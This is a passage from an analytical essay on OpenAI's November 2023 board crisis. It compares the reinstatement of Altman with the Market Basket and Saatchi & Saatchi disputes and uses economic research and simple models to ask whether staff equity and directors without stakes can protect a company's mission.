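The board's reason resembled the one OpenAI's directors gave nine years later. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, a ruling on a later dispute at the company, the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster (2026) wrote that the board had cited Demoulas's "failure to provide information to the Board". Demoulas admitted in that case that he had not given the directors what they asked for.

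On 16 July the headquarters staff demanded in writing that the board reinstate him and gave it until the next afternoon to respond. On 18 July most of the 200 office workers, 300 warehouse workers and 65 truck drivers walked out. They made up at most about 2 percent of the workforce, but the stores depended on them for deliveries. Store employees picketed in their own time and urged customers to shop elsewhere. Within two weeks, sales had fallen by more than 90 percent.

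The board fired eight managers it believed were the organisers. Its two new chief executives set deadlines for the other protesters to return to work, which the protesters ignored, and held job fairs that few people attended. The protesters went without pay for six weeks, and labour law did not protect them. On 27 August the cousins agreed to sell their 50.5 percent of the company to Demoulas and his side of the family for $1.6 billion, nearly all of it borrowed, and he got his job back. Laster found that the stoppage almost bankrupted the company but eventually made customers more loyal.

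#### What the staff stood to lose

Market Basket's employees had no shares, but they had a financial interest in who ran the company. The company paid between 15 and 20 percent of an eligible employee's annual pay into a profit-sharing retirement plan, which held more than $612 million by the end of 2014. About 6,600 people were eligible in 2009. If that number had stayed the same, the average account would have held about $93,000 at the end of 2014. According to OnLabor, a labour law blog, some long-serving workers retired with more than $1 million, and yearly bonuses often came to six to eight weeks' pay.

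These savings were much safer than a PPU. The nine relatives owned all the shares, so the plan could not have held any, and a collapse in the company's value would not have wiped out the money already in it. The risk was to future pay and contributions. Employees feared that without Demoulas the owners would sell the company and wages and benefits would then fall.

They also had reason to connect the plan with him personally. The plan lost money in 2008 on an investment in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the board he then controlled made up the loss from company cash. In May 2014, a month before his firing, he sent employees a letter attacking the board for replacing the plan's trustees with an outside firm. WSWS (2014), a socialist news site, attributed much of his popularity to his defence of the plan. The site is partisan and tends to look for material motives, but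 the letter shows that he wanted employees to see him as the plan's protector.

Market Basket's staff nevertheless asked only for his return and, as Christopher Mackin stressed in a commentary for PBS, "made no economic demands". OpenAI's employee letter did not mention money either. For many people at Market Basket, demanding his return was also the best available way to protect their pay, so they did not need a separate demand about wages.

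Laster found that Demoulas had led the walkout. Before the firing, Demoulas had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether they could get store managers to lock the doors if the cousins dismissed him. Demoulas denied any part in the revolt, but Laster did not believe him. Altman and Murati similarly exchanged messages about when to send the board the employee letter. Even so, few people would give up six weeks' pay just because a former boss wanted them to.

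#### His second removal

Directors removed Demoulas again in 2025, but no comparable walkout followed. He had fallen out with his three sisters, who together controlled about 60 percent of the company and had gradually replaced his allies on the board with three outside directors. In April 2025 the directors heard that his lieutenants were telling store managers to be ready to choose sides. Demoulas also had the company pay employees a $15 million bonus to recognize the events of 2014, without asking the board. The directors concluded that he was preparing for another fight.

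They suspended him and his lieutenants on 28 May and fired him in September. WBUR (2025) reported that in court he accused his sisters of wanting larger payouts for shareholders and denied planning a stoppage. Laster ruled for the directors in April 2026.

Demoulas's supporters tried to stir up resistance. Two suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites, and a social media account run by his publicist's firm promoted a newspaper article that called for a boycott. *What's happening inside Market Basket?* (Chesto, 2025) quoted one headquarters worker who found the atmosphere more hostile than in 2014. But Laster found that the company had performed well since Demoulas left. It was still expanding in autumn 2026, when *Market Basket Sets Grand Opening Date For Scarborough, Maine, Store* (WCYY, 2026) announced a new store. One of the directors' grievances against Demoulas was that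 his team had told them about the purchase of that site only minutes before telling the public.

The leader and the retirement plan were the same as in 2014, and many of the employees probably were too, since few full-time staff left each year. But the directors had prepared much better than the cousins. They suspended Demoulas and the likely organisers at the same time. They said at once that wages, benefits and the profit-sharing plan would not change, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported. After firing Demoulas, they promoted the company's own finance chief, whereas the cousins had brought in two executives from other retailers. Two of the sisters also said they did not intend to sell the company, according to The Salem News (2025).

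It is hard to tell which of these steps mattered most. The promise about pay fits a financial explanation of the 2014 revolt, because employees had less to fear the second time, while the suspension of the lieutenants fits an organisational one. OpenAI's directors took neither precaution. They left the executives who later opposed them in place, and they could not have promised that the tender offer would go ahead, because the money was Thrive's.

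### Saatchi & Saatchi in 1994 and 1995

The brothers Charles and Maurice Saatchi founded the London advertising agency Saatchi & Saatchi in 1970 and later listed it on the stock market. Institutional shareholders forced Maurice to step down as a director on 16 December 1994, after an all-day board meeting, according to The Independent's *Saatchi to be stripped of name*. An acquaintance told the paper that Maurice had never accepted that the agency belonged to its shareholders.

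David Herro, a fund manager at Harris Associates in Chicago, led the campaign. His firm held less than 10 percent of the shares, but some other large investors backed him. The investors objected to a proposed share-option deal for Saatchi worth an estimated $7.5 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Co-Founder of Saatchi & Saatchi Ad Agency Scorns New Regime, Quits*. They thought Saatchi was claiming rewards for a recovery in profits he had done little to bring about.

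Employees campaigned for Saatchi to stay, but the shareholders offered him only a lesser post, which he refused in January 1995. In his resignation letter, quoted in The Media Leader, he complained that holders of about 30 percent of the shares had given the directors their orders, and that the agency had treated the loss of clients as "a price worth paying". The Independent reported that the letter openly encouraged clients and staff to think about their own futures, and the share price fell.

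Three senior executives resigned soon afterwards: Jeremy Sinclair, the acting chairman and chief creative director; Bill Muirhead, who ran the North American business; and David Kershaw, who chaired the British one. They said they had had enough of the big shareholders' power politics. They joined the brothers in a new agency, M&C Saatchi. British Airways, one of the old agency's most important clients, moved its advertising there.

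Most employees did not follow Saatchi. He asked 40 people who worked on the British Airways account to join him, but his old agency reportedly persuaded them to stay, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Rival Agency Is Next Chapter In the Saatchi Saga*. The shareholders never took him back. The company history *Saatchi & Saatchi* records that the agency survived without him and later became part of the French group Publicis, with 5,500 employees and 152 offices.

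### How the cases compare with OpenAI

| | Market Basket, 2014 | Saatchi & Saatchi, 1994–95 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff stakes | No shares; bonuses and a retirement plan | Any shares could be sold on the stock market | Profit units, in some cases worth millions, and a pending sale |
| Outside option | Poor for most | Good for senior people with loyal clients | Good for everyone, after Microsoft's offer |
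| Leader's following | Staff, customers and suppliers | Senior executives and some clients | Nearly all staff, and the investors |
| Who could make the board yield | Staff and customers, by costing the owners money | Nobody, since the main shareholders accepted the losses | Staff, by threatening to leave the charity with an empty company |
| Result | Reinstated after about nine weeks | Never reinstated | Reinstated within five days |

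Market Basket's protesters had the smallest stakes but made the largest sacrifice, giving up six weeks' pay, while OpenAI's staff lost nothing by signing their letter. Because signing required so little, it is easier to believe that many of OpenAI's employees would have signed without any equity. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether they would have gone through with resigning.

Saatchi's case is closer to what might have happened if OpenAI's board had held out. The investors who removed him were prepared to lose clients and talented people, much as Toner was prepared to see OpenAI destroyed if the mission required it. They were able to hold firm because only a few people left. At OpenAI, 97 percent of the staff had threatened to go, and Microsoft had jobs for all of them, while Saatchi's supporters had to join an agency that did not yet exist.

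Employees' shares also worked differently at Saatchi because it was a listed company. Its staff could sell any shares they owned regardless of who was chairman, although at a lower price after Maurice Saatchi left. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, were waiting for a buyer who wanted Altman back before going ahead with the purchase.

In all three cases the leader had a strong personal following, partly because those are the cases people remember. Boards often dismiss chief executives without anyone walking out, but people rarely compare those dismissals with OpenAI. Demoulas's second removal shows that even a leader whose staff once shut down the company for him could be removed without much disruption.

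The owners of Market Basket were losing money every day, and in the end they could sell their shares for $1.6 billion. OpenAI's three remaining directors had no shares, so nobody could buy them out.

### Research on employee ownership

Economists have studied alliances between managers and staff for decades, mostly at listed companies facing a takeover. Pagano and Volpin's *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* (2005) presents a theoretical model of such alliances. A manager in the model may own few shares but value the job highly for reasons such as status and power. Generous wages then cost the manager little, because the shareholders pay for them.

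The alliance protects the manager in two ways. Long-term labour contracts make the company less attractive to a buyer who hopes to cut wages, and employees who want to keep their high pay can lobby against a takeover or refuse to sell their shares to the bidder. The model predicts higher wages where managers own less of the company, and lower wages after takeovers.

Altman fits the description of the manager unusually well. He plainly valued running the company, and he owned almost no OpenAI equity, so generous grants to staff cost him almost nothing. He had also signed the documents that governed when staff could sell. But the grants may not have been meant to buy loyalty, since technology startups routinely pay staff in equity.

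The model fits OpenAI less well in other respects. In the model, managers and workers unite against shareholders or outside bidders, but OpenAI's investors were on the same side as Altman and the staff. All three groups expected to gain from his return, and the charity's directors were alone on the other side. Demoulas doesn't fit the model neatly either, because he was generous to staff even though his side of the family owned almost half of Market Basket and so bore much of the cost.

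*Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions*, a later empirical study of companies whose employees have substantial voting rights, supports the idea of an alliance between employees and managers. Employees' votes made a hostile takeover less of a threat to managers, who then made acquisitions that reduced the company's value. Employees supported managers only where managers treated them well. This is probably the most relevant result for OpenAI, because it suggests that loyalty to a leader is hard to separate from good treatment by that leader, even in a large sample.

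#### Companies where employees hold votes

*When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance* (Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck, 2006) compared listed companies in which labour had a controlling voice with other listed companies. The labour-controlled companies invested less in long-term assets, took fewer risks, grew more slowly, created fewer jobs and were less productive.

One explanation of how employee shareholders vote is that they try to maximise the combined value of their wages and their shares. Someone who earns most of their income from wages gains little if a risky project succeeds and may lose their job if it fails, so they will prefer a cautious company, even if that lowers the share price somewhat.

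The same reasoning leads to the opposite prediction for OpenAI. Equity made up more than 60 percent of a typical pay package there, and employees with good job offers elsewhere had less to fear from a failed project. OpenAI's employees should therefore have wanted fast growth and tolerated a lot of risk. If OpenAI's mission sometimes required it to slow down, a workforce paid this way could be a greater obstacle than the cautious employees in the study.

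The study's comparison may also exaggerate the effect of employee control, because struggling or slow-growing companies may be more likely to give staff shares. Some companies set up large share plans to save cash on wages or to gain employees' support against a takeover. Partly for this reason, large plans bring only small average gains in productivity and pay. Small plans, covering less than 5 percent of the shares at companies of moderate size, do better and benefit both employees and shareholders. By Lightcap's estimate, OpenAI's staff held about a third of the company's value, far more than in a small plan.

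Across all kinds of companies, employee ownership seems to make little difference to performance. A meta-analysis of 102 studies covering 56,984 firms, summarised by the American employee-ownership organisation NCEO, found an average correlation of 0.04 between the two. That means employee ownership is associated with less than 0.2 percent of the variation in performance (0.04 squared).

Equity could still have influenced the employee letter. Shares are a weak reason to work harder because an employee's daily effort hardly changes the share price. But in November 2023, the whole workforce could restore most of the value of its equity in a few days by acting together, and each person had to give up little to do so.

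#### A formal voice for workers

Employees can also have a say in running a company without owning any of it. The law in many European countries gives workers seats on company boards, a system called codetermination, which Jäger and Schoefer review in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026). With such seats, OpenAI's staff might have learned of the case against Altman before the firing, or been able to object without threatening to leave.

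The best evidence on that idea comes from Finland, which in 1991 gave workers at companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) compared how companies above and below the threshold changed after the reform. This is more reliable than comparing companies with and without worker representatives, because the law decided which companies were affected.

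Representation slightly raised productivity and made companies a little more likely to survive. It had no effect on how many workers chose to quit, although a well-known theory holds that people who can complain effectively are less likely to leave. The reform was mainly meant to improve communication and gave workers little power to overrule anyone, so its effects are weak evidence about a crisis in which almost everyone threatens to resign at once.

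#### What carries over

Most of these results apply to OpenAI only by analogy. The studies mainly concern companies with ordinary shareholders, and several measure how employees use their votes. OpenAI's staff had a right to profits but no votes, and they worked under a charity that nobody could take over by buying shares. Pagano and Volpin's reasoning applies best, because employees can lobby for a manager without a vote. The findings on investment and growth apply least well, because they come from companies where employees had formal influence over ordinary decisions for years.

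OpenAI's staff had no votes in November 2023, and their power came from their ability to leave together. Market Basket's office workers, warehouse workers and drivers had no votes either, and they won by refusing to work. Limiting the votes attached to employee equity would therefore not have stopped either revolt.

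## Whether directors without stakes can protect a mission

OpenAI tried to protect its mission by ensuring that most of its directors held no equity. The three independent directors, who held none, voted to fire Altman during an employee share sale, but he was back within five days. Long before OpenAI existed, economists and lawyers had explained why directors like these might make decisions that hurt a company's share price, and why those decisions might not last.

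### The case for disinterested directors

A disinterested director holds no financial stake in the company they oversee. The main argument for such directors comes from law professor Henry Hansmann's 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*. A nonprofit may make profits but may not distribute them to the people who control it. Hansmann attributed the appeal of this restriction to "contract failure", which *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a Columbia Law Review article, still describes as the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist.

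Contract failure happens when customers or donors can't check whether they got what they paid for. Someone who pays for meals in a distant famine will never see the meals. The owner of an ordinary business could deliver fewer and keep the difference. A charity's managers have less reason to deliver fewer, because they can't keep the money.

The same reasoning applies to a company whose product might be dangerous. The public can't see whether OpenAI tested a model for three more months or released it early. A director with equity may gain from the early release, so outsiders have one less reason to distrust the judgement of a director without any.

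American law also treats a director's financial interest as grounds for suspicion. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that courts don't second-guess business decisions that directors make with care and without conflicts of interest. Directors who stand to gain personally from a decision can lose that protection, so boards often leave the decision to colleagues who have no personal stake in the result.

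This matters more in a charity, which has no shareholders to sue its directors or vote them out. Typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties. Hansmann's *Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (1981) proposed a stricter rule on self-dealing for nonprofits than for business corporations. OpenAI's 2019 restriction on which directors could vote had a similar aim.

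However, denying directors equity removes a bad incentive without giving them a good one. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, point out that a company can't design rewards for pursuing a goal as open-ended as benefiting society. They describe directors with such a goal as "agents without principals", because nobody can replace them for doing the job badly. The rule against equity also doesn't help select directors with good judgment about the mission.

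Hwang and Lund, on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025), argue that Hansmann's theory explains less than it used to. Students can now learn a lot from rankings about what they are paying for, yet universities are often nonprofits. Most dental practices are for-profit, even though patients can't easily judge the work. Hwang and Lund think nonprofits succeed largely because of a shared purpose. If so, a nonprofit's mission depends heavily on what its staff believe, and a rule about the directors' finances doesn't cover the staff.

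Companies controlled by foundations, which are more common in Europe than in the United States, provide some encouraging evidence. According to *Amoral Drift*, studies find that these companies do fairly well commercially, and that some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep the profit motive in check. But Fried and Reiter doubt that the best-known examples resemble OpenAI. Bosch and Patagonia have no outside investors, and the aims of the foundation behind the drug company Novo Nordisk fit well with its investors' interests. The directors of these companies therefore seldom have to choose between the mission and large sums of investors' money.

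### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, the power to make that decision hold. In their model, a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as a chief executive, both try to find out which of several projects is best, but they don't entirely agree on what "best" means.

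If the board learns enough to judge the projects, it picks its own favourite. If only the chief executive learns enough, the board approves his proposal, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. He then has real authority although the board could legally overrule him. The board's expected benefit is:

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of informing itself

Here E is the chance that the board is well informed, e is the chance that the chief executive is, and B is the value to the board of its favourite project. The fraction α measures how closely the two sides' goals agree, since the board can expect a value of αB from the chief executive's favourite project.

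Suppose, using invented numbers, that the board is well informed 30 percent of the time and the chief executive 80 percent. The board then makes its own choice in 30 percent of cases and approves the chief executive's choice in 56 percent (0.7 × 0.8). In the other 14 percent, neither knows enough to act. The chief executive therefore makes nearly twice as many of the decisions as the board, even though the board can fire him and no director has betrayed the mission.

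A principal, such as a board, has less time to investigate when it is overloaded or must decide urgently, which gives its agent more real authority. OpenAI's independent directors had other jobs, and after the firing they had to make a series of decisions within days.

The theory also bears on the complaint that Altman was not candid. Aghion and Tirole find that when a principal and an agent want sufficiently different things, the agent may share less information if the principal can overrule him. A chief executive who wants to sell a product may therefore tell the board less about it if the board cares about safety and can stop the product. This doesn't excuse misleading a board.

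By 17 November, Sutskever's memo had given the directors plenty of information about Altman, but they knew much less about what the staff would do. Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out resignations because it assumes that the agent would accept any project the principal would choose. They note that the right to quit becomes relevant when the principal's choice could badly hurt the agent. They also cite the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1951 defined a boss's authority as something workers accept only within an "area of acceptance". OpenAI's employees presumably accepted the board's right to set the company's direction, but they did not accept its firing of Altman with one sentence of explanation.

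#### People a company cannot own

Economists used to trace power inside a company mainly to ownership. Whoever owned the factory could decide who worked in it. In *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales proposed that power also comes from access to whatever the business can't do without, whether that is a machine, an idea, a client or a talented person.

Rajan and Zingales, in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms* (2001), used Maurice Saatchi's departure from his advertising agency as their example. Saatchi's colleagues and clients had grown used to working with him and would have been less productive without him, so his talent gave him influence over their talent and their business. The agency's shareholders couldn't own his talent or that influence.

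Rajan and Zingales thought that easier access to capital had made the problem worse. Managers who once depended on the company for equipment could now leave together, raise money and buy the same equipment. OpenAI's employees could leave even more easily by going to Microsoft, so the assets that the charity controlled gave them little reason to stay.

### A model of the decision to sign

A small model, with all numbers invented, can show how the employee letter might have gathered signatures so fast. Suppose one employee's equity would be worth the following amounts, where the Microsoft figure is whatever Microsoft would pay to replace it.

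| Outcome | Value to the employee |
|---|---|
| Altman returns | $3 million |
| Altman stays away and most staff remain | $1 million |
| Staff move to Microsoft and she goes with them | $2 million |
| Staff move to Microsoft and she stays behind | $0 |

If an employee signs and few others do, the board ignores the letter, and she has to work for managers who know she tried to remove the directors. Suppose she would pay $200,000 to avoid that. If many others sign and she doesn't, her colleagues and perhaps a returning chief executive will notice that her name is missing. Suppose she would pay $100,000 to avoid that.

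If many people sign, she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the board gives in and a 20 percent chance that everyone moves to Microsoft. Her equity is then worth $2.8 million on average (0.8 × $3 million + 0.2 × $2 million). After subtracting the costs above, her choices look like this:

| | Few others sign | Many others sign |
|---|---|---|
| She signs | $0.8 million | $2.8 million |
| She doesn't sign | $1 million | $2.7 million |

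Let q be the probability, in her view, that many others will sign. Signing is better for her if:

$100,000 × q > $200,000 × (1 − q)

Signing is better for the employee on average when q is more than two thirds. If she puts q at 30 percent at midnight, signing would cost her $110,000 on average, so she waits. If 500 people have signed by morning, q is close to 100 percent and refusing would cost her nearly $100,000, so she signs, even though her equity and her opinion of Altman haven't changed.

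Her $3 million does not appear in the condition, because one signature among 770 hardly affects what the board does, and her equity will be worth about the same whether she signs or not. *Amoral Drift* summarises a similar point that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales made about shareholders. A shareholder who would like a company to behave well may still sell to a bidder who will make it behave badly, because her shares alone won't decide the outcome and she doesn't feel responsible for it.

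The condition is therefore the same for someone with no equity, so a recruit who joined in September still prefers to sign once q passes two thirds. So does someone who wants Altman back for the sake of the mission. Even an employee who thinks the board was right may sign. If signing a letter she disagrees with feels like losing $50,000, her threshold rises to 83 percent, which is still below her likely estimate of q by Monday morning. Only people who would pay more than $100,000 to keep their names off the letter would refuse however many others signed.

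#### Where the equity matters

Money can still affect the outcome by motivating the people who start the letter. If an organiser can raise q from 30 to 40 percent by signing early and phoning colleagues, the model values that increase at $200,000 to her, which turns an average loss of $110,000 into a gain of $90,000. An organiser with ten times as much equity would gain far more. An ordinary employee whose signature raises q by a tenth of a percentage point gains only about $2,000 from that increase. A financial motive is therefore more plausible for the longtime employees who reportedly drafted the letter than for someone who signed after hundreds of others.

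Equity can also change what employees expect of each other. Even OpenAI employees who didn't care about money themselves could guess that many colleagues had a lot of it at stake and would probably sign. Rajan and Zingales described equity as a "coordinating device" in a similar case, a trading exchange that gives its customers shares so that each customer expects the others to stay. At OpenAI, the shared stake may have helped people predict that their colleagues would threaten to leave.

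Microsoft's offer made the threat believable. In this model, if the board refuses, employees get $2 million each if they all leave and $1 million each if they all stay, so they leave. If Microsoft had offered only $500,000, they would do better by all staying, and a board that knew this might ignore the letter. But even then, each employee would leave if they were convinced that everyone else would, since staying behind alone is worth nothing.

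Real employees had mixed motives and probably didn't calculate any of this. The model also assumes, without evidence, that refusing to sign would have cost $100,000. If the true cost was much lower, most signatures would need another explanation, such as loyalty or anger.

### The board's choice

The directors had to decide how to respond to a letter with 747 signatures. Suppose a director with no equity scores each outcome from 0 to 10 by how well it serves the mission. If Altman leaves and the staff stay, the score is 10. If he returns with a new board, it is 4. If he leaves and nearly all the staff go to Microsoft, it is 1, because the charity would then control an almost empty company.

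Let s be the chance that the staff really leave. The director should hold firm if:

10 × (1 − s) + 1 × s > 4

This is true only if s is below two thirds. A director who thinks the staff will probably leave should give in, for reasons that have nothing to do with money. Keeping directors free of equity can't prevent this kind of defeat, because the staff are threatening the mission itself.

The result depends heavily on the score for an empty company. A director who gave it 5 would hold firm even if every employee were certain to leave, since 5 is better than 4. Toner's statement that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission implies a high score, and Sutskever's "definitely" no implies a low one. Two people with no equity could disagree about the score just as sharply.

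Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff gave the directors less reason to think that losing the staff would serve the mission. If the staff had scattered, their work might have slowed, which a cautious director could welcome, but it would have carried on if they had moved to Microsoft.

### How the rule performed in November 2023

The board acted despite the risk to the share price, and the three independent directors held out for days under pressure from investors. Having no equity to lose may have made that easier.

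This is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because Sutskever cast the fourth vote despite his $4 billion stake. Nobody can tell whether Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo would have voted differently if each had held a few million dollars of equity.

The directors' decision to fire Altman didn't last. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a law class, observes that the charity kept formal control from 2019 while "parallel power centers" began to form. He writes that a company's legal form "widens the freedom to choose" but "never guarantees the choice". OpenAI's directors had more freedom than most boards and used it, but the charter couldn't make 770 employees keep working there.

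#### The director who changed sides

Sutskever was the only one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman to hold equity, and he was the first to change sides. On Monday he signed the letter in which staff threatened to quit, while the other three were still prepared to find out whether they really would. Someone who believes in disinterested directors would expect this.

In the model, a stake could make a director give in earlier. Suppose he cares about the mission exactly as before, but his equity adds 3 points if Altman returns, 1 if Altman stays away and the staff remain, and nothing if the staff leave. Holding firm now scores 11 if the staff remain and 1 if they leave, and giving in scores 7. He gives in once the chance of a walkout passes 40 percent, while his colleagues without equity wait until it passes 67 percent. But if a walkout is almost certain, they all give in.

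But a director with no equity would also give in at 40 percent if he scored an empty OpenAI at minus 5 rather than 1. Someone who had spent nearly eight years building the company might easily feel that way. Sutskever was the only founder and the only employee among the four. He saw the staff's reaction firsthand, and he had close friends on the other side. Any of these differences could explain why he gave in first, and all of them are compatible with his own explanation that he feared OpenAI's destruction.

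The sample is also tiny. If equity made no difference and one of the four directors had to change sides first, there would be a one in four chance that it would be the director with equity. Separating the effect of money from the effect of working at OpenAI would require observing an outside director with a stake, or an employee on the board without one. The only employee on the board without a direct stake was Altman, whose own job was in question.

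### Whether the board was simply badly prepared

Many people would blame the failure on the directors' conduct rather than on the board's structure. The directors gave no examples of Altman's lack of candour, had no lasting replacement ready, and had not secured the support of the executives or Microsoft. *Amoral Drift* suggests that the nonprofit board may have misread how employees and Microsoft would react because it was so far from the company's daily life. The chapter presents this explanation as speculation.

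Rajan and Zingales similarly criticized Saatchi's directors. In their view, a board that wanted more control should have started building it much earlier, by taking an interest in who reported to whom and who dealt with which clients. For OpenAI's board, the equivalent would have been to get to know the senior researchers well, build its own relationship with Microsoft, and agree in advance what would happen to a share sale if the chief executive left.

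In the model, preparation has a real chance of working. If the board had published convincing examples on Friday, more employees might have felt that signing was wrong, and fewer would have expected their colleagues to sign. The letter might never have gained enough signatures to put those who refused at a disadvantage. Market Basket's directors managed something similar when they removed Demoulas in 2025.

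Preparation also has drawbacks. Aghion and Tirole show that a principal who interferes more gets less initiative from the agent, and Rajan and Zingales accept that close involvement may not be worthwhile for owners. Sutskever also thought that Altman would act against the directors if he learned of their discussions, so consulting more people would have increased the risk of his finding out. Even a full explanation would not have got the staff paid for their units if Thrive still refused to buy without Altman. Better preparation would probably have improved the board's chances a good deal, but it seems very unlikely that it would have guaranteed success.

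### Directors with too much freedom

Fried and Reiter think the trouble with directors without stakes is that they answer to nobody. Most critics worry that mission-minded directors will resist investors too little, but Fried and Reiter worry that they may resist too much and end up harming both the investors and the mission.

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee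 what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which the directors had tried to prevent.

Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the OpenAI directors' attempt to increase safety had probably reduced it. The directors had thought Altman could not lead a safe OpenAI, he said, and "He's still there." He added that the board members who cared about safety had gone, as had leading researchers who shared their concern.

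The order of events supports him but doesn't establish the cause. The researchers might have left anyway as OpenAI became more commercial, and nobody knows what Altman would have done with a board that never challenged him. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two failures are a small sample. Fried also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, so he is not entirely an outsider.

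The two boards were also overridden by different groups, Ben & Jerry's by its parent company, Unilever, and OpenAI's by its own staff. Giving investors the power to remove mission-minded directors, as Anthropic does, might make those directors more careful. But it would not have helped OpenAI's directors resist their staff in November 2023, because the investors and the staff both wanted Altman back.

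#### Whether a stake would have given them more weight

Directors without equity may also find it harder to persuade people who have it. Fried and Reiter quote the legal scholars Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, who write that public-interest directors typically "lack shareholder backing or financial leverage" and so have largely symbolic influence. OpenAI's directors couldn't offer the staff money to replace a cancelled sale, and no large group of owners backed them. A director with $50 million of equity could at least have told the staff that he or she would lose money too.

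The board was more than "symbolic", since it removed a chief executive and, in the settlement, kept him off the board for months. Investors might have listened more to a director with a large stake because they expected that director to want the same things they did. If they were right, the director would also have been less likely to say anything they disliked.

Commitment might make up for the lack of a financial stake. *Amoral Drift* cites research suggesting that companies owned by foundations do well when the foundation's directors see themselves as "virtual owners" of the business. A director can feel that way without holding equity, but developing that feeling takes time and close involvement. Toner had been on OpenAI's board for only about two years.

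### Whether staff equity can serve a mission

OpenAI might not have had many employees without offering equity, even though equity looks so far like a danger to the mission. Startups rarely earn enough to pay scarce experts in cash and have trouble borrowing from banks, so they pay in shares of future profits. OpenAI's leaders believed that the charity had to build advanced AI itself to influence how the technology turned out. If they were right, equity served the mission by attracting people who could build it.

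OpenAI attracted excellent researchers before it had any equity to give. Its founding announcement in 2015 said its research would be "free from financial obligations", and *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) argues that this helped it hire top researchers, including Sutskever. But OpenAI had only around 100 staff when it introduced the capped-profit company in 2019. Hiring without equity may have worked for a small laboratory but not for a large one competing with Google.

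Equity probably also affects who applies. Someone who joined a charity for a salary in 2016 had shown some interest in the mission, while someone who joined in 2023 for a package with $2 million in equity might have cared just as much or not at all. As the stakes grow, an employer learns less about people's motives from their decision to join.

Rajan and Zingales describe equity that vests over several years as "glue" that holds a company together. They also warn that a company is fragile if people join it because they expect it to succeed, since one misstep can give competitors an opening just as the company is weakest. OpenAI's equity tied employees to the company's success, but it gave them no particular reason to support the charity's directors in November 2023, when doing so was no longer the same as supporting the company's success.

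Paying staff partly for safety might bring their financial interests closer to the mission. *Amoral Drift* considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, but points out that safety is hard to measure and that some dangers may appear decades after the shares vest.

### Profit incentives and government

Six months after they lost their seats, Toner and McCauley (2024) wrote in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had joined the board cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's structure could be a model for others, and thought that if any company could have governed itself successfully, it was OpenAI. They called on governments to regulate AI.

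They had obvious reasons to prefer this explanation, since it blames the incentives for a defeat that others blame on the directors. But accepting it meant giving up a view they had held for years, and they are among the few people who have seen the structure from the inside. Their argument is strongest as a claim about reliability, because one failure shows that such a board can lose, though not that every such board will.

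*Amoral Drift* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its title is Hart and Zingales's term for the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments under market pressure. The chapter argues that OpenAI guarded against the wrong people. It limited shareholders' power but gave equity to employees and Microsoft, whose labour and computing power it couldn't do without. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" because they have a shareholder's interest in profit and can also bring the company to a halt.

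This account explains well where the power lay but is less convincing about motive. The chapter treats the employees as "profit-driven" largely because they owned equity, and a letter that almost everyone signed can't confirm that profit was their motive. Their power also didn't depend on their motive. Taking away their equity would have weakened one reason to revolt, but employees with high salaries and no equity could still have quit together and left OpenAI with almost no staff, if they were equally hard to replace and had somewhere to go.

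Competition limits what any one board can achieve even if its staff stay loyal. Fried and Reiter argue that if an AI company whose directors have no financial stake gives up a profitable opportunity for its mission, companies without such directors will rush to take it. They therefore doubt that private arrangements can protect the public from serious dangers, and the Harvard chapter gives the same reason for doubt.

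Government has weaknesses too. People who have grown rich from AI can spend money on elections, as Brockman has done, and a legislator may understand the technology less well than a director. But a national law that covers every company is harder to escape than a decision by a charity's board. OpenAI's employees could escape the board's decision by moving to Microsoft, whereas such a law would still apply at any other company in the country.

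## Rules on stakes and control adopted since 2023

OpenAI has rewritten most of its rules on control since 2023, partly because two state attorneys general insisted on changes. The published rules cover who sits on the board, what directors must consider and when the state gets advance notice. None of them covers a threat by nearly all the staff to leave, which is what defeated the board in November 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI's close rival, has different safeguards but seems to have left the same gap.

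### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. Under the plan, the charity would no longer oversee the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, Kathy Jennings, and California, Rob Bonta, reviewed the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI told Bonta that its directors had decided to keep the charity in control.

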